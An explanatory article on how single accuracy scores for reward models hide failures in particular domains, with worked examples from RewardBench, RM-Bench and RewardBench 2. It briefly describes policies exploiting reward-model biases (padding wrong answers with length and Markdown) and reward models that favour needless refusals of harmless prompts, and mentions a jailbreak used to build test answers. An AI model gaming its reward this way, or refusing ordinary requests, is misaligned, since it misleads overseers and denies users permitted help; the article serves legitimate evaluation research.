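# How average accuracy scores for reward models hide failures in particular domains

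## What a reward model's accuracy score measures

A reward model scores or compares answers to a prompt. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models to train those systems and to choose among their outputs. They need reward models because nobody has a formula for a good answer. People can usually say which of two answers is better, and a reward model extends many such judgments to answers that no person has read. Developers tend to summarize a reward model's quality with a single number, its accuracy, which is how often it ranks the better of two answers higher.

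### Training on preference pairs

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one labelled better (chosen) and one labelled worse (rejected). The label may come from a person, from another language model acting as a judge, or from an automatic check such as running a piece of code. Developers usually start from an existing language model and swap its last layers, which predict the next word, for a layer that outputs one number. They then fit that number to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. In the form that Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, use, with the two answers marked as chosen and rejected, it reads:

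$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$. The left side is the probability that a labeller picks $y_c$ over $y_r$. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_c$ leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, so a score of 4.5 means little without the score of another answer to the same prompt.

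Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ (the model's adjustable numbers) that make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log\left(1 + e^{r_\theta(x,y_r) - r_\theta(x,y_c)}\right)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of training pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The loss for a pair is close to zero when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and increasingly large as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen answer's.

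### Uses of the scores

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the language model being trained, called the policy, answers a batch of prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The policy therefore learns to produce the kinds of answers that the reward model systematically overrates. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how earlier researchers used word overlap with a reference text as the reward and got policies that wrote disfluent text with excellent scores.

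Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the pairs still need labels, which a reward model can supply. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then used each of nine reward models to score the answers and build a dataset. For each prompt, the top-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The researchers then trained one policy on each dataset.

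DPO also works in the other direction: a policy trained this way contains a reward model of its own. Its implicit score for an answer is

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + \beta\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained policy gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability under the model from which training started, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the two may drift apart. The term $c(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one compares two answers. This is why ordinary chat models turn up on reward model leaderboards.

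In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. This involves no training, but developers also use the method to build training data, keeping only the top-scoring answers for a further round of training.

### Scoring a pair

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model prefers the chosen answer. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, write it as

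$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in D} \mathbb{1}\left[r(x,y_c) > r(x,y_r)\right]$$

where $D$ is now the set of test pairs, $|D|$ is their number, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as a miss. Guessing gives 50%.

For example, Liu and colleagues show three answers about Schrödinger's cat with their scores from one public reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The correct answer explains that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and scores 4.48. The second answer only changes "superposition" to "entanglement", which makes it false, and scores 4.47. The third repeats that error, adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and scores 4.66.

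When the correct answer is paired with the second one, its lead is 4.48 − 4.47 = 0.01, so the indicator equals 1 and the pair counts as a full success. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that lead corresponds to a probability of only 50.2% that the correct answer is preferred. When the correct answer is paired with the third, the lead is −0.18, the probability falls to 45.5%, and the pair counts as a failure. Accuracy over the two pairs is 50%, but a test containing only one of them would have given the same model 100% or 0% on the same question. Best-of-N sampling over all three answers would have returned the long, wrong one.

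Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two answers' scores, which the training loss uses. It can therefore compare reward models that score on different scales, and it also works for models that output no number. A generative reward model, for example, is a language model that writes out a judgment before stating which answer is better. The test checks whether the model picks the chosen answer.

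A generative reward model's score depends on its instructions as well as on the model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried two prompts on every generative model, one asking for the best of four answers and one asking for a rating of each answer alone, and reported whichever worked better. The order of the answers also affects the result, so Frick and colleagues randomised which came first. More recently, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combined a scalar and a generative reward model in one system.

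### From held-out pairs to benchmarks

For several years, researchers published little about how good reward models were. Gehrmann points out that the 2022 InstructGPT paper, which made RLHF standard for chatbots, contained no evaluation of its reward model. Developers who did check their reward models used held-out data, meaning pairs set aside from the same collection as the training pairs.

According to Lambert and colleagues, disagreement among the labellers capped accuracy on the usual held-out sets at somewhere between 60 and 70%. Newer preference collections such as UltraFeedback came with no test set. A held-out set also covers only the kinds of prompt that its collectors gathered, so accuracy on a collection of summaries is little evidence of accuracy on code.

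Researchers responded with benchmarks that cover several domains, a domain being a named part of a test set, such as code, math or safety, that gets its own score. Four of them matter most here:

- RewardBench (2024), from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 pairs in four sections called Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning, and adds older held-out sets as a fifth.
- RM-Bench (2024), from Liu and colleagues, covers chat, code, math and safety with 1,327 prompts, and varies the length and formatting of right and wrong answers to see whether style sways the score.
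- Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE (2024), from Frick and colleagues, combines 16,038 human votes with 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, and compares the results with policies trained on the reward models' labels.
- RewardBench 2 (2025), from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains and mostly asks for the one correct answer out of four, so that guessing gives 25%.

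All of this is still current practice, including the oldest part. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* calls RewardBench the most widely used test and says that scores on it are close to saturation. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a November paper on generative reward models, reports accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses five benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs that emphasizes factual and logical correctness.

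### One row of a leaderboard

The RewardBench paper of 2024 lists a model called Ray2333/reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct, ninth among the open models in its main table. Its overall score is 76.9. The row behind that number looks like this:

| Section | Pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 97.8 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 50.7 |
| Safety | 740 | 86.7 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 73.9 |
| Prior Sets (older held-out data, at half weight) | about 17,200 | 74.3 |
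| Overall | | 76.9 |

The model is nearly perfect on Chat, where the better answer is mostly easy to spot. It does about as well as random guessing on Chat Hard, which contains trick questions and answers that differ subtly. The overall score does not show this gap. The next model down the table, tulu-2-dpo-70b, scores 0.8 points lower overall but almost ten points higher on Chat Hard.

The Ray2333 model's 50.7% on Chat Hard is an average that hides results well below chance. Chat Hard pools six sets, and Lambert and colleagues give the results for each in an appendix. On 100 natural comparisons, the model gets 90.0%. On three adversarial sets, where the rejected answer typically reads well but addresses a slightly different request, it gets 32.8%, 29.3% and 30.4%. Those percentages work out to 85 correct out of 272 pairs, while guessing would get about 136. The model is usually wrong on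 this kind of pair, so anyone using it for best-of-N sampling would do better to reverse its choice in these cases.

The model's overall score of 73.9% on the Reasoning section hides a similar split. It scores above 90% in each of the six programming languages but 55.7% on math.

More recent results show the same pattern, so it isn't only a weakness of an old, small model on an old test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, as a generative judge. The model averaged 80.4% on RewardBench, with 93.5% on Chat and 61.4% on Chat-Hard. On RewardBench 2, scored without the Ties domain, it averaged 55.8%, but it got 26.7% on precise instruction following (requests such as avoiding a certain letter), where guessing gives 25%. That last figure comes from only 60 prompts, so it supports little beyond the conclusion that the model was close to chance.

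*DualEval* (2026) compared a public reward model's choices with human votes on real chatbot conversations. The model picked the response people preferred in 70.8% of 120 math pairs and 57.3% of 195 coding pairs. A proprietary reward model did better in both domains, at 87.5% and 73.9%, but the gap between math and coding was about the same.

### Three claims behind one number

A reader may take a headline score of 76.9 to support any of three claims, and researchers who publish such scores rarely say which one they mean.

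- **The model is good on this test.** For the Ray2333 model this is true in a modest sense: 76.9 is well above the 50 that guessing would earn. But the figure belongs to a particular choice of pairs, a particular way of weighting the sections, and labels that may contain errors. With other choices the same model would have a different score.
- **The model is good in every domain.** Its own row refutes this. An average can stay high while one component sits at chance, and here some of the pairs inside that component are far below chance.
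- **The model is good for training.** This is what most people choosing a reward model want to know, and pairwise accuracy does not measure it directly. Lambert and colleagues left the link between their scores and the usefulness of a model in RLHF as a "crucial next step". Malik and colleagues took that step a year later and concluded that high accuracy is a prerequisite for strong RLHF training but not sufficient for it. A survey from February 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), still describes the relationship between accuracy and the trained policy's performance as "poorly understood".

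## Choosing the answer pairs that make up the test

Anyone building a test for reward models has to decide where the prompts come from, who writes the answers, how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one, how many answers each prompt gets, and who judges which answer is better. These decisions can change a score substantially. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a public reward model, scored 99.4% when Lambert and colleagues tested it on the Chat section of RewardBench, but 61.3% when Liu and colleagues tested it on the Chat domain of RM-Bench. Both tests take most or all of their chat prompts from AlpacaEval, and the main difference between them is in the answers.

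### Where the prompts come from

The easiest source of prompts is an existing benchmark for language models, because it often comes with reference answers, unit tests or answers that other models have already written. RewardBench uses AlpacaEval and MT-Bench for chat, HumanEvalPack for code, the MATH dataset for math, and XSTest and similar sets for safety. RM-Bench takes its prompts from nearly the same datasets. But developers know these prompts well and may have trained on them.

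For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unpublished, real chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. They started with around 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. The safety prompts come from an existing dataset, and the researchers wrote one small set themselves.

How informative the score is also depends on whether the test prompts resemble those the reward model will score in use. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this in a synthetic setting, using a reward model in place of true human preference, which nobody can compute. They trained ten reward models from the same base model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each in turn served as the "golden" model, whose scores counted as the truth, while the other nine served as imperfect copies of it, giving 90 combinations. For each combination,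 they measured how often the copy agreed with the golden model on test pairs. They then optimised a policy with the copy, by best-of-N sampling or PPO, and measured how much of the possible improvement in golden score the policy missed. In this setup, a test is useful if accuracy on it predicts that loss. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means that the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

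With best-of-N sampling, accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the loss on math prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. So a developer who wants to pick the best of several math answers should test on math. This pattern disappeared with PPO, where the correlation between math accuracy and the loss on math was only 0.15, the lowest of any category. The researchers suspect that different kinds of prompt influence one another during PPO training. Rewording the test prompts also steadily weakened the prediction under PPO, but mattered less under best-of-N.

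### Who writes the answers

In most pairs in RewardBench's Chat section, the chosen answer comes from a strong model and the rejected answer from a weaker one. The percentages in this table are AlpacaEval win rates, which measure how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Set | Pairs | Chosen answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | GPT-4 Turbo (97.7%) | Alpaca 7B (26.5%) |
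| AlpacaEval Length | 95 | Llama 2 Chat 70B (92.7%) | Guanaco 13B (52.6%) |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | Tülu 2 DPO 70B (95.0%) | Davinci003 (50.0%) |
| MT-Bench Easy | 28 | Rated 10 out of 10 | Rated 1 |
| MT-Bench Medium | 40 | Rated 9 | Rated 2 to 5 |

Of the 20 open models in the main RewardBench table, 18 scored above 90% on Chat. A reward model can reach that score by favouring the better-written answer, whether or not it is correct. Length is one cue it could use, and the AlpacaEval Length set removes that cue by pairing two models whose answers average 1,790 and 1,774 characters. Scores on that set are a little lower, but more than ten models still pass 90%, so they must be using something other than length. The pairs don't show whether that is correctness or tone, structure and fluency.

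Liu and colleagues tried to remove the difference in authorship, so GPT-4o writes both answers for most of RM-Bench. In the chat domain, it first writes a correct answer. The researchers then use a jailbreak, a long prompt full of examples of the unwanted behaviour, to make it insert a factual error. In math and code, they sample several answers to the same prompt and keep one that passes an automatic check and one that fails it, so GPT-4o makes those errors without being told to. For harmless prompts that sound alarming, the rejected answer is a refusal, which GPT-4o produces under an over-cautious instruction. For the 284 harmful prompts, GPT-4o writes the refusal, but an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B writes the harmful answer. A reward model could get these pairs right by recognising which model wrote each answer, although the answers also differ so much in content that it hardly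 needs to.

When Malik and colleagues built the factuality questions for RewardBench 2, they found that reward models had more trouble with wrong answers that models had produced naturally than with wrong answers produced on instruction. Using only natural errors would have left too few questions, so a little over half of the final set uses errors produced on instruction. If the same difference holds for RM-Bench, its chat pairs, which use inserted errors, are probably easier than pairs with natural errors of the same size would be.

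A second problem is that reward models slightly favour the style of the model they were built on. Malik and colleagues collected answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and had reward models rank them. Reward models built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than other reward models did, and the same was true of Qwen and Tülu. The effect persisted when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. A test whose chosen answers all come from one family therefore gives that family's reward models a small advantage. RewardBench 2 draws its answers from 20 models for this reason. Taking both answers in a pair from the same model also helps, since any preference for that model's style should raise both scores.

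RewardBench's math pairs give the clearest sign that authorship can outweigh content. They set reference solutions written by people against wrong solutions written by a version of GPT-4. A reward model with no mathematical ability should get about 50%. In Lambert and colleagues' results, an older model from the OpenAssistant project, reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2, got 4.3%. It separated the two groups almost perfectly but scored the wrong solutions higher, probably because it favored text that reads like a chatbot's. Some of the high scores are suspect for the same reason. Another OpenAssistant model, with only 1.4 billion parameters, got 95.1% on these pairs, where GPT-4o got 72.5%, but only 49 to 68% on the six programming languages. Lambert and colleagues warn that the format of the reasoning data may contain such spurious cues.

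Wen and colleagues found that it mattered rather little who wrote the test answers. Taking them all from the policy they were going to optimise did not consistently predict its performance better than using RewardBench's original mix. But their setup would have missed much of the problem, because all ten reward models, including whichever one served as the golden model, came from the same base model and so probably shared the same stylistic leanings. They differed in the number of flipped labels. The result is good evidence that test answers need not come from the policy itself, but it gives little reason to think that who wrote them can be safely ignored when comparing reward models from different families.

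### How far apart the answers are

MT-Bench shows the effect of the quality gap fairly cleanly, because the prompts and the grader, GPT-4, stay the same while the gap shrinks. The Ray2333 model, whose 76.9 on RewardBench hid near-chance performance on Chat Hard, got 100% on pairs rated 10 and 1, and 97.5% on pairs rated 9 and 2 to 5. On a third set, where the chosen answer was rated 7 or 8 and the rejected one 5 or 6, it got 78.4%. These sets have only 28, 40 and 37 pairs, so the figures are imprecise, but a fall of about 20 points is unlikely to be chance. Some of the fall may come from the labels, since Lambert and colleagues note that the closest pairs differ mostly in style, such as a short answer against a long one. They placed this third set in Chat Hard, which helps keep the Chat scores high.

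When the gap in quality between paired answers is wide, reward models score high and the test barely distinguishes them, but the narrowest gap is not necessarily best. Wen and colleagues ranked many answers to each prompt by golden score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. The part they used affected the test's predictive value more than which model wrote the answers. The most informative pairs set a middling answer against a poor one for best-of-N sampling, and a very good answer against a middling one for PPO. They attribute this to PPO pushing the policy further, towards answers that the golden model ranks near the top, which makes agreement with the golden model on good answers more important.

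### Separating correctness from style

RM-Bench also controls the presentation of the two answers. GPT-4o normally writes at length and uses Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and bullet points. Liu and colleagues have GPT-4o strip the formatting from each answer to get a detailed plain version, then summarise that into a concise one. In the chat domain, the correct answers average 40 tokens (word fragments) in the concise version, 351 in the detailed one and 423 with Markdown. In code, the versions are much closer in length, at 503, 628 and 664 tokens.

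With three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one, each prompt yields nine comparisons:

| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average of the three cells on the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Easy accuracy covers the cells where the right answer is longer or better formatted, and Hard accuracy covers those where the wrong answer is. The overall score is the average of these three accuracies. A reward model that scored answers only on correctness would get the same accuracy on all three, while one that scored them only on length and formatting would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

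Real models fall in between. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average in the paper, 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where style favors the wrong answer. The Hard score is slightly worse than guessing.

The scheme works only if a concise version of a wrong answer keeps the error. If a 40-token summary drops the mistake, an answer labeled wrong is actually right. The scheme also assumes that correctness matters more than anything else. That seems reasonable for math and code, but some readers might prefer a detailed answer with one small error to a single correct sentence.

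### Two models with the same average

The models BTRM_Qwen2_7b and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct look interchangeable on the RM-Bench leaderboard of 2024:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

BTRM and SOLAR score only two points apart on Normal pairs. But BTRM strongly favors long, formatted answers, which raises its score on Easy pairs and severely lowers it on Hard ones. SOLAR mildly favors short, plain answers, so it does better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones.

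Their tie is a product of the grid, which contains exactly as many Easy comparisons as Hard ones. Suppose a different test keeps a third of its pairs Normal and lets the share of Easy pairs, $e$, vary, so that the Hard share is $2/3 - e$. Then the expected scores are

$$\text{BTRM} = 90.7e + \frac{69.7}{3} + 34.5\left(\frac{2}{3} - e\right) = 46.2 + 56.2e$$

$$\text{SOLAR} = 57.5e + \frac{67.6}{3} + 69.4\left(\frac{2}{3} - e\right) = 68.8 - 11.9e$$

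The two lines cross at $e = 0.331$, just under a third. Above that, BTRM wins; below it, SOLAR does.

| Easy share | Hard share | BTRM | SOLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 46.2 | 68.8 |
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 65.0 | 64.8 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 74.3 | 62.9 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 83.7 | 60.9 |

Most test builders don't choose this share deliberately. It depends on how they collect answers. Someone who pairs a polished chatbot with a clumsy one will tend to get mostly Easy pairs, and will conclude that BTRM is far ahead. SOLAR's scores fit this pattern. It had the lowest Chat score of the 20 open models in the main RewardBench table (81.6%), but the highest of the 20 models in the RM-Bench table (78.6%).

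The right mix of comparisons depends on how the reward model will be used. If a policy writes all its answers in much the same style, best-of-N sampling will mostly produce Normal comparisons, on which the two models perform similarly. In reinforcement learning, the policy can change its style, and with BTRM it could raise its reward by adding length and Markdown to wrong answers. This risk is visible in BTRM's Hard score but not in its average.

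### Three rejected answers instead of one

Outside its Ties domain, RewardBench 2 reports best-of-4 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the one correct answer out of four gets the top score. Malik and colleagues chose this format partly because guessing earns less than it does on pairs, which leaves more room between a good model and a useless one. They built the six domains in different ways:

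| Domain | Prompts | Source of the wrong answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Models' natural errors, and errors made on instruction | Two language models must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Answers that break an added rule | A program tests the rule |
| Math | 183 | Models' natural errors | Majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check |
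| Safety | 450 | Answers that comply where the model should decline | Written criteria and a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt | Manual check of the method, not of every item |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | Manual check |

In the precise instruction following domain, all four answers to a prompt come from the same model. If they came from different models, a weak answer that follows the instruction might be paired with an excellent one that breaks it, and it would be unclear which should score higher.

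The new format lowers scores even if the questions are no harder. Suppose a reward model ranks the correct answer above any given wrong answer 90% of the time, and suppose the three comparisons are independent. The chance of winning all three is then

$$0.9^3 = 0.729$$

so a pairwise accuracy of 90% turns into a best-of-4 accuracy of about 73%.

The three comparisons are never quite independent, however, because they all involve the same correct answer. A model that assigns random scores ranks the correct answer first 25% of the time, rather than the 12.5% that cubing 50% would predict. Once the correct answer has beaten one wrong answer, it probably has a high score, so its chance of beating the second rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If it beats both, its chance of beating the third is 3/4. Multiplying 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 gives 1/4.

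Prompts also differ in difficulty. Imagine a model that is always right on 80% of prompts and guesses separately on each comparison for the rest. Its pairwise accuracy is 90%, but its best-of-4 accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 82.5%. In general, if $p$ is the average accuracy over the three comparisons, then

$$3p - 2 \;\le\; \text{best-of-4 accuracy} \;\le\; p$$

provided that $p$ is at least 2/3. The upper limit applies when the model's failures all fall on the same prompts, and the lower one when no prompt has more than one failure. For a pairwise accuracy of 90%, best-of-4 accuracy can be anything from 70% to 90%. The cube is close to the bottom of that range.

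The format affects the claim that RewardBench 2 is much harder than its predecessor. Malik and colleagues report that leading models score 20 or more points lower on it. One of their reward models got 88.9% on RewardBench and 72.6% on RewardBench 2. A model that wins 88.9% of single comparisons would win three independent ones 70.3% of the time (0.889 cubed), so the format alone could account for the whole drop in that case. The calculation is rough, since the prompts differ and the Ties domain has its own scoring, but a lower score on RewardBench 2 is not by itself evidence of harder questions.

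The Ties domain measures something that ordinary accuracy doesn't. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score them about equally while placing them all above "brown". The domain's score combines two checks. First, every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one. Second, the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. If red scores 3.0, green 2.8, violet 2.5 and brown 1.0, the model passes both. If red scores 5.0 and the rest stay the same, the model passes the first but fails the second, because the correct answers now span 2.5 points while only 1.5 points separate violet from brown. A policy trained on the second set of scores could gain more reward by always answering "red" than by avoiding wrong colors.

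More answers per prompt may also make a test more informative. When Wen and colleagues used five answers per prompt instead of two, the correlation between accuracy and the policy's loss rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the two-answer figures, about 0.04. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers per prompt generally worked better than adding prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test grew. The researchers then fixed the number of comparisons labellers had to make instead, and simulated labellers who sometimes make mistakes. Extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-N sampling, with quickly diminishing returns, but brought no significant advantage for PPO.

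### Who decides which answer is better

Programs and known solutions give the most reliable labels, but only for code, math and rules that a program can test. For everything else, test builders rely on people or language models for labels, and how the builders handle doubtful cases changes how hard the test is.

Lambert and colleagues told their checkers not to skip a pair because the choice was difficult, since that would have made the test artificially easy. The checkers did remove pairs in which both answers were wrong, and threw out about 10% of the MT-Bench material. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues dropped any chat prompt for which an annotator found an error in the correct answer or could not confirm the error in the wrong one. Of 519 prompts, 183 remained according to the paper's text, and 129 according to its table of statistics. In those that remained, GPT-4o had answered correctly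 and the annotator could confirm the inserted error.

For RewardBench 2's factuality questions, Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort answers into accurate and inaccurate, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of the four answers was the most accurate. They discarded the roughly 30% of questions on which the two models disagreed. This removes bad labels, and probably many of the hardest questions too. Because of this filter, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked the labelled answer on every remaining question, yet it scored only 73.3% on factuality when the researchers tested it as a reward model. Presumably the instructions differed between the two occasions. If so, about a quarter of a language model's judgments can depend on the instructions it is given, which matters whenever such a model supplies the labels.

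### Overlap between training and test data

A reward model can score well because its developers trained it on the test prompts or on similar data. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have wrongly trained on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench data. Milder overlap is legitimate and common. RewardBench's older held-out sets are the test portions of preference datasets, and several models in the paper's tables were trained on the training portions of the same datasets. One model, hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b, is named after Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. It scored 75.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness test, the highest of all the models listed, but only 48.8% on RewardBench overall, slightly worse than guessing.

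Using new prompts is the obvious remedy when developers have studied the old ones, but it works only for a time. RewardBench 2 is now a standard test in published work, so developers can study it just as they studied the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues also made sure that none of its prompts overlapped with twenty common benchmarks for language models. If a reward model benchmark shares prompts with the benchmarks used to judge the finished policy, the two sets of scores may agree only because of the overlap.

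Developers can also fit a benchmark without ever training on its prompts, by trying many datasets and settings and keeping whatever raises the score. Malik and colleagues saw signs of this with the first RewardBench. Scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, which they had not tuned to either test. They call this a possible case of "metric capture".

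The evidence is only suggestive. Their own models share a few recipes, so scores on the two benchmarks should move together regardless. They report a correlation of 0.97 for 17 of these models, but three of those were made deliberately bad by training on data with flipped labels, and such outliers inflate a correlation. Without those three, the correlation in the published scores is about 0.90.

Two of their models, which differ only in training data, give a more direct hint that some high scores on the old RewardBench reflect fitting to that test. The first was trained only on the Skywork collection, which its makers had assembled from existing data to score highly on existing benchmarks. The second was trained on Skywork plus a broader collection. The Skywork-only model scored higher on the old RewardBench, 87.1 to 85.9, but lower on RewardBench 2, 65.8 to 68.0. These gaps are small and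 rest on a single training run per model.

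## Dividing the test into domains

A domain score is itself an average, as the Ray2333 model's result on Chat Hard showed. Some domains combine pairs that require opposite behaviour from a reward model, so a model can score respectably by getting one kind right and the other wrong.

### Opposite errors inside one Safety score

RewardBench's Safety section has 740 pairs. In 490 of them, the prompt is a request for something harmful and the chosen answer is a refusal. In the other 250, the prompt is harmless and the refusal is the rejected answer. These 250 come from XSTest, which, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, contains both harmless prompts that only sound dangerous and unsafe prompts that resemble them. A typical harmless prompt is a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

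A reward model that preferred the refusal every time, without reading the prompt, would get 490 of the 740 pairs right, or 66.2%. A Safety score in the sixties is therefore no evidence that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Two models in Lambert and colleagues' results come close to the two extremes:

| Subset | Pairs | Better answer | Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | UltraRM-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
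| Dangerous requests | 100 | Refusal | 93.0 | 18.0 |
| Offensive requests | 100 | Refusal | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | 154 | Refusal | 80.5 | 66.2 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 136 | Refusal | 90.4 | 37.5 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts | 250 | Helpful reply | 41.6 | 94.8 |
| All, weighted by pairs | 740 | | 71.2 | 58.0 |

Qwen scores the needless refusal higher on most of the harmless prompts, so a policy trained with it could learn to refuse ordinary questions. UltraRM scores the harmful answer higher on 82 of the 100 dangerous requests. Both section scores look mediocre, but the two models need to be corrected in opposite directions. Which model ranks higher also depends on the mix of pairs. If refusals and helpful replies counted equally, UltraRM would lead by 67.0 to 64.0.

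The totals in the last row differ from the published ones, which are 76.3 for Qwen and 54.3 for UltraRM. Until 9 September 2024, the scoring code swapped the counts for the two XSTest subsets, according to a comment in the file on Hugging Face. The change that fixed this, natolambert's *Update src/constants.py*, shows that the old weights were 250 for the harmful prompts and 154 for the harmless ones. Those weights reproduce the published figures. Under them, a model that always preferred refusal would have scored 79.2%, more than Qwen. The mistake, which nobody could have spotted from the section scores alone, also made some models look closer than they were. The published Safety scores of tulu-2-dpo-70b and stablelm-2-12b-chat are 83.9 and 82.6, but with the right counts they become 84.5 and 78.1.

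RM-Bench has the same structure. Liu and colleagues built its safety domain from 284 prompts that a model should refuse and 157 that it should answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, describe how the official code combines them: it pools the two halves by count, then takes the plain mean of the four domains. With $a$ for accuracy on each half, the safety score is

$$\text{Safety} = \frac{284\,a_{\text{refuse}} + 157\,a_{\text{respond}}}{441}$$

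A reward model that always prefers refusals scores 64.4% on safety. Harmless prompts make up 36% of the safety score but only 8.9% of the overall score, because safety is one of four domains. If a model's accuracy on harmless prompts fell by 30 points, its overall score would fall by 2.7 points, which a modest gain elsewhere would offset.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem while trying to reduce a reward model's bias toward long, formatted answers. They changed how much each training pair counted, which raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons from 42.4% to 56.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, going from 66.9% to 66.4%, but accuracy on the harmless safety prompts collapsed. They noticed because they tracked the two halves of the safety domain separately, and they traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs.

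### Three ways to score 58 on Chat Hard

Chat Hard doesn't have two opposite right answers, but its six sets are hard for different reasons.

| Set | Pairs | Starling-RM-34B | tulu-2-dpo-13b | UltraRM-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench answers with close ratings | 37 | 91.9 | 70.3 | 86.5 |
| Natural comparisons | 100 | 91.0 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Rejected answer fits a similar prompt | 134 | 31.3 | 71.6 | 48.5 |
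| The same, with the similar prompt from GPT-4 | 92 | 39.1 | 25.0 | 43.5 |
| Unhelpful answer from GPT-4 | 47 | 76.6 | 51.1 | 53.2 |
| Hand-made traps | 46 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 43.5 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 57.2 | 58.3 | 58.6 |

The three totals lie within 1.4 points of each other. Starling is excellent on ordinary comparisons, even close ones, but prefers the off-topic answer in about two thirds of the third set. Tulu scores 40 points higher on that set, yet does worse than Starling on the fourth, which is nearly the same except for where the similar prompt came from. That difference shouldn't matter to a model that checks whether an answer fits the request, so Tulu probably relies on another cue that works in one set but not the other.

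### Five ways to divide a test

Most benchmarks divide their tests by task, as RewardBench and RM-Bench do with chat, code, math and safety. This takes almost no effort, because each source dataset already has a task label, and it leaves hundreds of pairs in most groups. The results show which kinds of work a reward model can judge, but not which mistakes it makes.

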